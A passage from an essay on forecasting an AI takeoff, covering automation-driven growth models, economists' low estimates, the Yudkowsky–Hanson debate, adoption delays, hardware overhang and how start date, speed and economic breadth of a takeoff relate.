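The estimates of past automation come from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which listed a hundred or more essential tasks in each sector and estimated how far machines had taken over each one by various dates. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity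 since then (growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain) would have been lost.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated two futures. In one, AI continues the historical pattern. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues the past pattern | The whole economy becomes like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people in improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
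| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In a later version, with σ lowered to 0.2, growth in the second case is faster and reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026).

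When the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without reaching it, one ratio decides whether growth explodes:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output

If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year and that output grows by 3%, including population growth. The historical automation rate, estimated at 1.7%, then makes Φ about 0.98, and the computer industry's rate of about 4% makes it about 2.1. Φ reaches 1 at an automation rate of 1.75%. The historical estimate relies on a chatbot's judgements about thousands of tasks and dates, which are not nearly accurate enough to distinguish 1.7% from 1.75%.

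Over the next few decades, the pace of automation matters much more than whether machines eventually do every task. In the historical case, Jones and Tonetti ran the model with 3% of tasks that machines can never do, with full automation at a finite date, and with the in-between case described above. The three growth paths were indistinguishable for 75 years.

Bayesian Investor disputes that pace. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many kinds of work. The blog forecasts that robots will match a typical person at general labour by about 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. It also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. That goes too far, because σ would still determine how much a shortage of energy or land limited output. However, AI might expand the energy supply much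 faster than anyone can expand the supply of skilled people.

### How growth could explode despite bottlenecks

Automating a task raises the ceiling on output more when fewer tasks are left for people. Suppose σ is one half, AI takes over another 1% of today's tasks every year, and nobody changes jobs. The ceiling rises by 1% in the first year, by 2% in the year after AI reaches half of the tasks, and by 11% in the year after it reaches 90%. It doubles in the year after AI reaches 98%, and automating the last 1% removes it.

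*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) relies on the intuition that if full automation is possible, it is hard to construct a scenario in which automating the final tasks doesn't bring explosive growth. The paper describes slow automation as one of the more compelling objections. But automation would be slow only if AI that can do everything needed far more computing power and data than AI that first speeds up growth.

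*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several connected sectors. Ideas get harder to find in each sector, but two feedback loops counteract these diminishing returns. Progress in one sector helps research in others, as better software might help engineers design chips, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns.

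In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors led to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent the singularity if automation spread fast enough. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how strong the feedback loops are and, when tasks are hard to substitute, how quickly AI takes over more of them.

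Fast enough automation can overcome a bottleneck. At Jones and Tonetti's historical rate, the set of tasks that need people halves about every 41 years, and at the computer industry's rate, about every 17 years. Suppose it halved every two years instead, with σ at one half and people moving to the remaining tasks. The earlier ceiling would quadruple every two years, so output could double every year even though people always kept some of the work. This would also require enough AI and equipment to do all the automated tasks.

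Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) links the speed of automation to investment. The share of tasks that AI can do depends on effective compute, and investors weigh the cost of adding compute against the output it will bring. Building up chips and equipment quickly costs extra. Automation raises output, which pays for more compute and further automation.

GATE can produce explosive growth if the loop continues until AI can do nearly everything. When growth takes off depends heavily on how much effective compute full automation requires, and how steeply it rises depends on how much more compute the hardest tasks need than the easiest, much as in Davidson's 2023 model. GATE and Jones and Tonetti's model both include bottlenecks, so a large part of their disagreement is about how to forecast automation. GATE starts from computing power, while Jones and Tonetti's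 model starts from seventy years of economic history.

### Tasks that AI may be slow to take over

Physical work is the usual candidate for a lasting weak link. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) models an economy with one cognitive task and one physical task, in which automating the physical task takes ten million times as much computing power. In the model, computing power grows by about 22% a year, and AI takes over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical task after 92.

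The 80-year gap depends on that growth rate. If computing power doubled every year, the two dates would be about 3 and 27 years away, and the gap would shrink to about 23 years. The computing requirements are rough guesses, and the physical task might depend more on better robot hands than on computing power. Still, faster growth in computing would shorten a bottleneck that looks almost permanent in Bara's example.

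Checking AI's work could be another weak link. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's capacity to verify AI's work will limit growth once AI can carry out most tasks cheaply. This bottleneck would get worse as AI did more work, because there would be more to check. They warn that using AI to check AI gives false confidence when both miss the same errors. Companies could also skip the checks, which would raise measured output for a while but leave hidden errors.

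### The low estimates of Acemoglu and Cowen

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates the effect over ten years by multiplying two numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks that AI does profitably × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu put the share at about 4.6% and the saving at about 14.4%, which gives a total gain of 0.66%, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion and Bunel (2024) questioned some of these choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, more than seven times Acemoglu's estimate for the same decade.

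The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to growth. His reasons are close to Baumol's: slow-changing sectors such as government, health care and education make up much of the economy, and human bottlenecks matter more as AI gets better. By 2060, the extra growth would make output about 18% higher, not far from the 13% in Jones and Tonetti's historical case.

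The history of US growth gives some support to low estimates. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Perhaps each of these technologies only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same. But none of them could do most of the work that people do, so they are a better guide to AI that remains a tool than to AGI.

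The main reply to Acemoglu is that his calculation assumes a small, fixed set of tasks. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the low estimates consider recent models such as GPT-4 but not future ones. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) note in *Bridging Distant Ideas* that Acemoglu's evidence on cost savings came mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI. Acemoglu inferred that savings on harder tasks would be smaller, which was reasonable for the models of the time.

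The share of tasks AI does matters more than how much it saves on each one. If AI did Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks at no cost, his formula would give a gain of only 4.6%. If it did 30% of tasks at half the cost, the gain would be 15%, or about 1.4% a year over the decade. That is about twenty times Acemoglu's estimate, but still far from explosive growth. The reply is much weaker against Cowen, whose estimate doesn't depend on a fixed list of tasks.

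By late 2026, Acemoglu's assumptions about AI look badly out of date. The best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours, and many of the tasks used to measure that are harder than the easy ones behind his savings figures. His conclusion about output has held up better so far, since world growth is still about 3%, but the decade he was forecasting isn't over.

Jones and Tonetti's historical automation rate also looks too low for work on a computer. In his May 2026 slides, Jones still treated whether agents could automate most coding as a question for the next decade. By October, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company saw no significant speed-up in its progress, which is consistent with a weak link limiting it. Anthropic's doubled pace suggests that such limits can ease, at least in AI research.

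This evidence has little bearing on physical work. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to weak links, while O'Neill and colleagues attribute it largely to whether people expect AGI at all. Someone could expect AGI in 2028 and still agree with the economists about growth for a while afterward. If cognitive work is a third of the economy and the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and other work (σ) is one half, perfect AI raises output by at most 50% until displaced workers, new inventions or robots improve the other two-thirds.

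## Whether a takeoff starts inside AI companies or across the economy

AI could start to change the rest of the economy, through robots, new inventions and displaced workers, before it reaches superintelligence or only afterwards. The order depends on what AI has to improve in order to keep getting better. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI finds better algorithms for existing chips, improves chip technology, and runs the robots and factories that make more chips. A takeoff could happen inside a few AI companies if better algorithms are enough, but if AI needs all three loops, much of the world's industry has to take part.

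| What AI improves | Part of the economy involved at the start | Likely early signs | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms only | A few AI companies, with revenue of about 0.1% of world output | AI capabilities rise faster while economic growth stays normal | Probably more than three years of AI progress in under a year |
| Algorithms and chip technology | Also the chip industry, with sales of about 0.7% of world output | Computing gets cheaper unusually fast | Months or longer for each new generation of chips |
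| Algorithms, chips and the industrial base | Industry and construction, about a quarter of world output | Orders and prices for machinery rise, then robot and electricity production | Several years for output to double, then about a year for each doubling |

The chip figure comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association's total of $792 billion in sales for 2025, and the industry figure comes from the World Bank. Both are rough because only part of each sector would be involved at first.

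Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates about a 60% chance that a software explosion, driven by better algorithms, would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. It gives about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into the same period. The full paper puts the chances of compressing these amounts of progress into four months at about 40% and 10%.

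A "year of AI progress" here includes the usual gains from extra computing power, so algorithms would have to supply those gains too. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that software efficiency and computing power for experiments have each recently grown three- to fourfold a year, or 9- to 16-fold combined. Three years of combined growth is a gain of roughly 700- to 4,100-fold, which would take six years from software alone at its usual pace.

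Better chips take longer to arrive than better algorithms. Davidson guessed that AGI would speed up hardware research 100-fold. If computing per dollar normally doubles every two years, that speedup would produce a design twice as good every week. But an advanced chip takes about three months to make, and a better manufacturing process may need new machines. The company also has to make enough new chips to add significantly to the computing power it already owns.

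### How fast robots could expand industry

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast industry could grow if robots replaced all its workers. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. He then applied John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest possible growth of an economy that produces all its own inputs, which include labour once factories can make robot workers. Binder found that physical output could then double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays.

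The current economy grows far more slowly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An automated economy could reinvest much more, and Binder calculates that it would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output.

Growth would be slower at first in a takeoff across the economy, because few robots exist and the machine tools that make them are scarce. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates that energy production would double within about four years of full automation, then double again in roughly half that time. Investors would compete for machinery and builders, so physical goods would get more expensive before they got cheaper. Factories might hire more people during the boom. Outsiders would therefore notice this takeoff early, whereas a software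 explosion could be nearly over before it affected prices.

These figures assume that producers keep using the methods of 2017. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets them switch to methods that suit robots better and gets doubling times of four to eight months. But all of Binder's estimates assume AI that can do the work and robots that can replace people. The person who reposted an interview with him on a discussion forum (Moorhouse, 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) objected that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but show very little about how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the tables make it hard to argue that industry is physically unable to grow this fast but don't show when robots will be good enough.

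### Yudkowsky and Hanson on one project or many

People argued about where a takeoff would happen long before language models. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated it at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky expected one AI project to improve so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson expected growth to speed up across many firms that trade with one another.

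In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the dispute as a question about how improvements spread. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that other countries already had. But early humans kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because human genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. A single AI project could pull ahead in the same way if its improvements didn't work in other companies' systems, or if it kept them secret.

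A leader's advantage also depends on how fast everyone is improving:

leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2<sup>lead time ÷ doubling time</sup>

A seven-day lead makes a project only 1.3% more capable than its rival if ability doubles every year, but 128 times as capable if ability doubles every day. Yudkowsky leaned towards a local takeoff mainly because he expected improvement to be this fast, which would matter more than the number of projects or how much they shared. In Binder's slower industrial case, the same calculation makes a country with a two-year lead four times as productive as its rival.

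Hanson's main objection to the idea that a small AI project could overtake the world, in a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, is that the rest of the world is also trying to innovate. He thinks of intelligence as skill at many separate mental tasks, each needing its own well-made software modules. A small project would have to improve thousands of modules faster than everyone else combined. AI that helps write software would help the project's competitors too. If the project hid its work to stop this, it would lose the revenue it needed to grow. Hanson compares the idea to someone in the year 1000 imagining that a blacksmith could forge "industry" alone and rule a city with it.

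Yudkowsky had argued in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that steady growth was unlikely once AI improved itself. With a constant outside researcher, progress might follow a straight line, y = mt, but it becomes exponential, dy/dt = my, when the improvements feed back into the research. He expected such a loop either to fizzle out or to explode, because only a narrow range of returns would keep it at a pace people could follow. A commenter replied that m can take any value, so there is no sharp line between slow and fast. The feedback equation partly supports this reply. With the exponents of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 used earlier, a thousandfold gain took between 3.4 and 13.6 years, which is slow enough for people to follow.

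*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of predictions both men made in passing, judged that Hanson had probably done a little better. But AI's development fits neither picture well. Methods have spread between companies, as Hanson expected. Reasoning models, for instance, appeared at OpenAI in 2024 and then at its competitors. However, general training methods have replaced much of the module-by-module work that was supposed to hold a single project back.

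The leading projects are also no longer small. Four cloud companies planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Hanson doubted that a project with "a tiny fraction of world resources" could take over within weeks, but his objection is weaker against a handful of very large companies that each keep their best models to themselves for months. A takeoff could then be confined to one industry but spread across several projects.

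A takeoff spread across many firms could also be fast. Hanson notes in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that each past change of growth mode took less time than the old economy took to double. The economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so the next change would take less than fifteen years if it followed this pattern. Yudkowsky argues that even a takeoff shared by many AIs could exclude people, since nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain.

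### The case for broad automation

The dispute is now more about which work AI automates first than about how many projects take part. On the software-only view, AI automates AI research first, becomes superintelligent, and only then transforms the economy. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett instead expect AI to take over ordinary jobs in many industries first, and economic growth to explode as a result. They argued this at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, with Tamay Besiroglu.

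One argument for expecting a takeoff to start across the economy is that little growth comes from formal research. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research spending accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of this, and private and public research together accounted for roughly 0.4, or a fifth of the total. About half came from giving workers more equipment. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. On this view, AI would therefore create the most value in the work that employers spend the most on.

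This is a good argument about where AI will earn money, but a weaker one about what will happen first, because an AI company has a special reason to automate its own research. Much of the value of most research goes to other people, but a company that finds a better training method gets both a better product and AI that is better at doing research.

Epoch objects to the software-only view because research needs experiments as well as ideas. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. Epoch calculates that if ideas and experiments were equally hard to substitute for each other, a software explosion would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. Forethought's scenario, in which three years of progress happen in one year, needs an efficiency gain of at least 700-fold. These two forecasts can't both be close to right, and much of the difference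 comes from that elasticity. Epoch acknowledges that AI research may be unusual.

Epoch also doubts that AI could master research before ordinary jobs. It judged that reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. The others include preparing tissue samples and operating microscopes. By the time AI can do all 14, it should also be able to do many routine jobs, so large numbers of people would lose work, and voters and governments would react, well before science sped up dramatically.

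Medical research is a poor stand-in for AI research, though, since AI researchers work almost entirely on computers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a stronger version of this reply in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. IT is about 1% of the economy, and the well-defined coding that AI does best is a small part of IT. But AI research offers many scores that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. AI could become very good at this one kind of work, and the resulting methods would improve AI at everything else. Patel imagines AI compressing the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year.

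Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty is in choosing what to measure and building the training data. If AI is optimized for a bad score, it improves only that score. Patel replied that machine-learning researchers already make most improvements in data themselves. In a study he ran with the student Jerry Han, better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did, and the data improved mostly through better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic text. AI could plausibly learn to do both. His reply addresses Wu's point about data better than the one about scores, which is close to Bodkin's worry about validity.

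The evidence from 2026 favours the software-only view that AI research speeds up before the wider economy does. Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, while the world economy is still growing about 3% a year. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change, although Epoch had expected computing power to drive most progress. But this evidence doesn't show that AI can keep speeding up AI research without more chips. Anthropic has committed $900 billion to computing and expects customers in many industries to help pay for it. If most of that computing is necessary, research inside AI companies and automation outside them will have to grow together.

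The share of the economy that AI has automated so far is poor evidence for either view. In the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, with Erdil and Besiroglu, one of them points out that this share is very small, so extending its trend would put full automation centuries away. Neither accepts that forecast, and they prefer to ask how many major abilities AI still lacks.

### Cotra's three curves

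The two sides could agree on when AI will automate AI research and still expect very different things afterwards. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, expresses the difference in years of physical-technology progress per calendar year, where one year of progress is the annual average in fields such as batteries and robotics over roughly the past 20 years.

Cotra draws three curves for a world in which AI automates the intellectual side of science in 2028:

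- **Fast takeoff.** The curve stays nearly flat while AI improves its own software, then shoots up to centuries' worth of progress in months or even days.
- **Slow takeoff.** The curve starts to rise earlier but climbs more gradually, because AI also has to automate the physical production of chips.
- **No takeoff.** The curve barely rises.

The fast curve matches a takeoff driven by algorithms alone, and the slow one matches a takeoff that needs the whole industrial base. Even the slow curve is far steeper than anything in history. At a steady 1.5 years of progress per calendar year from 2028, the world of 2038 would have the technology otherwise expected in 2043. At 50 years per calendar year, it would pass that level in less than four months. Cotra argues for slowing AI down so that people might get a year or two with the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrives, which would still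 mean 50 to 100 years of progress per calendar year.

This yardstick is harder to distort than world output because falling prices don't hide progress, but it is harder to measure. Battery makers can track cost and energy density, but robotics has no comparable figure, and someone has to decide how to average progress across fields. The yardstick also measures what engineers have learned to make, which may be years ahead of what most people own.

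### Why useful AI can take decades to change an economy

Before a new AI ability can affect output, firms have to pay for the AI and trust it enough to adopt it, regulators may have to approve its use, and managers then have to reorganise work around it. If the new way of working needs factories, laboratories or power plants, someone has to build those first.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI's economic effects will be spread over decades, because new methods have to be turned into products and those products then have to be adopted across the economy. Methods can improve quickly, but people and institutions change more slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a hospital needs evidence that a diagnostic system works on its own patients, even if the system does well on a benchmark.

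Electric power is their main precedent. Thomas Edison's companies opened their first public power stations in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. They took roughly another two decades to reach half. Many early adopters replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big productivity gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt their factories around the flow of work.

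There is a similar gap between having AI and benefiting from it. US Census Bureau surveys found that the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 70% of firms used AI, based on a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The two surveys asked different questions of different firms, so comparing them doesn't show how much AI use grew. In the executive survey, more than 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years.

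National figures are more consistent with an effect from AI. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its recent average of 1.4%. AI probably doesn't account for all of the extra 1.3 points. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of AI use in 2024 that implied a total gain of between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Even if the whole gain had come in 2025, it would explain between a tenth and two-thirds of the increase. AI use has grown since that study, so the effect could be larger now, but productivity growth also varies from year to year for other reasons, and one strong year isn't enough to show how much AI contributed.

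AI's own output, meanwhile, has grown rapidly. *Import AI 459* (Clark, 2026) describes a paper by economists, including some at Anthropic and the Bank of Canada, that puts the US AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.8% of the American economy. They estimate that the sector's output, adjusted for quality, was growing by 2,600% a year, or 27-fold. (Output would grow this much if spending tripled while the price of equally good AI fell to a ninth.) The economists stress that conventional statistics barely show such growth. AI's users didn't necessarily become 27 times better off, since much of the extra output may go to uses of little value.

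The "normal technology" argument is strongest against a quick rise in the output of hospitals, schools and factories. It is weaker against a software-only takeoff, because an AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy. Its staff understand the technology, it faces few regulatory obstacles, and most of the work is already done on computers. The case against a software-only takeoff therefore depends mainly on Narayanan's separate argument that people will remain a bottleneck inside AI companies too.

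### Why the delay may shrink

Falling prices speed up adoption. Roodman and Bye wrote for Epoch AI in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, faster than that of any other transformative technology. At that rate, AI that now costs 100 times as much as a worker would cost the same as the worker in less than two years.

More capable AI can also do some of the work of adopting AI, such as connecting itself to a company's software, learning how the company operates and training the staff. Binder argues that firms will absorb AGI more like skilled new workers than like cars or trains. New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start, so customers may switch to them before older firms have finished reorganising. Today's AI still needs a lot of supervision, which may be one reason so many executives see no benefit yet.

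Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that beat people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. This shrank the gap between the two dates from 104 years to 69. Changes this large within a year suggest that the respondents had no firm basis for either date.

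Binder thinks slow adoption could delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. Regulation could slow it too, but if one state or country banned the robots, the factories would be built in another. This argument holds for goods that people can trade, but it is much less convincing for health care or schooling, where patients and pupils mostly depend on local providers and rules.

The parts of the delay that AI can't shorten also matter more as the other parts shrink. Suppose a new way of working now takes ten years to spread, with six years of planning, software and training, and four of approvals and construction. If AI speeds up the planning, software and training tenfold, the total falls to 4.6 years. A hundredfold speedup saves only about another six months. Getting below four years requires faster approvals and construction. Even in Binder's fully automated economy, electricity production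 takes about four years to double the first time.

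## How the three forecasts depend on one another

The three questions are separate, but an answer to one can make an answer to another more or less likely. The date of a takeoff affects how much of the economy can take part in it. For example, if electricity production takes four years to double, that is a serious obstacle for someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 but a minor one for someone who expects it in 2043. Steepness is linked to both the date and the share of the economy involved.

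### Combining probabilities and medians

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that takeoff starts by the end of 2028 and a 40% chance that it lasts less than a year. The chance of both is 60% × 40%, or 24%, only if the two are independent, meaning that learning the start date wouldn't change the forecaster's view of the length. In general,

chance of early and short = chance of early × chance of short if early

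and the forecaster hasn't given the last number. If every short takeoff starts by 2028, the chance of both is 40%. If short takeoffs happen only after 2028, it is zero. Anything from 0% to 40% fits what the forecaster said, so a government that multiplied the two answers could be badly wrong about the case it most needs to prepare for.

Separate forecasts leave even more unspecified when the economic share is added. With two options for each question (early or late, fast or slow, narrow or broad), there are eight combinations. Describing them takes seven probabilities, since all eight must sum to one. Someone who gives only one probability per question has supplied three numbers and would need to give four more.

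Medians have a similar problem. Suppose a forecaster thinks three worlds are equally likely:

| | Start | Superintelligence | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Second world | 2029 | 2030 | 1 year |
| Third world | 2033 | 2034 | 1 year |
| Median | 2029 | 2034 | 1 year |

The median dates are five years apart, but the median takeoff lasts one year, and no world has a takeoff of five years. Subtracting the average dates does give the average length, which is three years here, but forecasters avoid averages because a small chance of a very late date moves them a long way. To find the median length, a forecaster has to calculate the length in each world, or in each run of a model, and take the median of those lengths.

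### The difficulty of building AGI

Forecasts of takeoff's start date and steepness are linked partly because forecasters define AGI differently. A weaker definition gives an earlier start and a longer takeoff, so a survey could find that early dates go with long takeoffs even if every respondent expected the same events.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* describes a link between takeoff speed and the arrival of AGI that doesn't depend on definitions. In the report, if the amount of training AGI needs stays the same, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because earlier AI systems do less to speed up research.

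For example, suppose AGI needs a million times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, or six orders of magnitude more. Effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and by a whole one after that, because AI is then helping. The result depends on how far the 20% level is from AGI:

| Distance from the 20% level to AGI | Time until the 20% level | Length of takeoff | Time until AGI |
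|---|---|---|---|
| 4 orders of magnitude | 4 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 1 order of magnitude | 10 years | 1 year | 11 years |

The second takeoff is three years shorter, but AGI arrives three years later because AI helps with only one of the six orders of magnitude. A forecaster who becomes convinced that takeoff will be steep, but still thinks AGI is just as hard to build, should therefore expect AGI later.

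The link reverses if the forecaster is unsure how hard AGI is. Davidson's upper limit of nine orders of magnitude between the 20% level and AGI assumes AGI needs 10<sup>36</sup> operations. If it needs only 10<sup>31</sup>, the limit falls to four orders of magnitude. So if AGI is easy to train, it would tend to arrive early and after a short takeoff.

An early date is evidence for a steep takeoff if a forecaster is mostly unsure how hard AGI is, but for a gradual one if they are mostly unsure how much AI can do before AGI. Two forecasters could therefore give identical ranges for the date and the steepness but draw opposite conclusions about steepness when AI reaches a milestone sooner than they expected.

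### Hardware overhang

A compute overhang, also called a hardware overhang, could make a late takeoff steeper. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) explains that if there is already enough hardware for many powerful AI systems when somebody writes the software, many could be running almost as soon as the first.

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg discussed this at a philosophy conference in Munich, in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). Sandberg summarised their argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). It depends on whether hardware or software is the last thing that developers need:

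- **Hardware comes last.** The first human-level AI needs about the largest computer its developers can afford, so they can't run many more copies. The takeoff can at first go only as fast as hardware improves.
- **Software comes last.** Hardware has kept improving past the level that a human-level AI needs. Once the software works, developers can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version.

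Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. He thought software could well be what holds AI back, because computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical improvement in AI. Some research also can't be sped up by hiring more people, since 10,000 people probably can't do in one year what 1,000 do in ten. The longer the software takes, the more AIs the same budget could run once it arrives. If the price of computing halves every two years, a budget that could run one human-level AI when the hardware first becomes good enough could run 32 ten years later and about 1,000 after twenty years.

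A later takeoff needn't be steeper, because hardware might stop improving before the software arrives, or the extra copies of the AI might have little to do while they wait for the results of experiments. An early takeoff could also be steep, because training an AI now takes far more computation than running it. In Davidson's example, a developer that had just trained AGI could run 100 million copies of it on a tenth of the hardware used to train it. This hardware overhang could already be enormous in an early takeoff, though it would be larger in a later one.

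OpenAI argued for short timelines on the grounds that reaching AGI sooner would make the takeoff slower. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* disputes this argument because Altman was also seeking more chips. A commenter on that post used two thought experiments to show that reaching AGI sooner doesn't always slow the takeoff. If a century of technical progress happened overnight, extremely powerful AGI would exist tomorrow, after a takeoff of one day. If everyone on Earth hibernated for twenty years, AGI would come twenty years later and the takeoff would be just as fast.

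Hurrying AI development therefore makes takeoff slower only if it speeds up everything except whatever is holding AI back. In the overhang argument, the supply of chips is holding AI back, so building more chips is the one way of hurrying that does not make takeoff slower.

Another commenter, who works on AI chips, replied that no idle stock builds up, because new chips go straight into use and developers see what each larger system does. The commenter also said that chips designed for today's models might not be able to run a very different kind of AI. This second point is a real limit on the overhang. The first is less convincing, because a company can divert busy chips as well as idle ones, and could move those running its chatbot to a better system within days. The post's author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion of computing deals in 2025. On balance, the objection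 seems right, and the chip boom has probably cancelled much of whatever a fast start gained.

A pause could also create an overhang. Hadshar and Lintz point out in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* that a ban on large training runs adds to the hardware available when the ban ends. One commenter guessed that a six-month pause would later shorten takeoff by three months, assuming that hardware and algorithms contribute about equally to progress and that the pause stops only algorithms from improving. The pause would then be worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months before it. Another commenter thought a month during takeoff was worth ten earlier ones for safety research, in which case the pause would do more harm than good.

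### Why a later takeoff could be more gradual

Unlike an overhang, slower growth in computing power and staff lengthens a takeoff. At the growth rates Davidson assumed without help from AI, crossing four orders of magnitude takes 5.7 years while developers can keep raising the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run, and ten years once they can't. A takeoff that begins after the easy increases in spending have ended could therefore last almost twice as long.

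When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, the takeoff in *AI 2027* came later and lasted a little longer.

Which effect is larger depends on what causes the wait. If developers lack an important idea, hardware accumulates in the meantime and the eventual takeoff is steeper. If they lack computing power, no hardware overhang builds up, and the takeoff proceeds at the pace they can add chips. Someone who moves their date for AGI from 2028 to 2040 therefore has to decide which of these explains the delay before predicting how it affects steepness.

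### Early dates and the time for adoption

Kokotajlo expects short timelines to produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. He thinks world output will double in a year or less once superintelligence exists. The takeoff would count as slow only if weaker AI first spread through the economy quickly enough to double output over four years, and there isn't much time for that if superintelligence is only a few years away.

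The table shows how quickly growth would have to rise, starting from 3.1% in 2026. It assumes that the growth rate rises by the same factor every year, just fast enough to complete a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling begins.

| One-year doubling begins | Yearly factor by which growth must rise | Growth in the year before |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 4.1 | 66% |
| End of 2030 | 1.8 | 41% |
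| End of 2034 | 1.3 | 28% |
| End of 2043 | 1.12 | 23% |

For takeoff to be slow in Christiano's sense, world growth would have to reach about 13% in 2027 and 66% in 2028 if superintelligence arrives on Ruth's date. If it arrives on Colin's, growth would only have to rise from 3.1% to 3.5% in the first year and keep rising at that rate. Ruth and Colin could therefore agree completely about how fast companies adopt new technology and still disagree about whether takeoff will be slow.

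An early date makes a fast takeoff in output likely only if adoption is quick enough for superintelligence to transform the economy almost immediately, which Mina doesn't expect.

### How the economic share affects steepness

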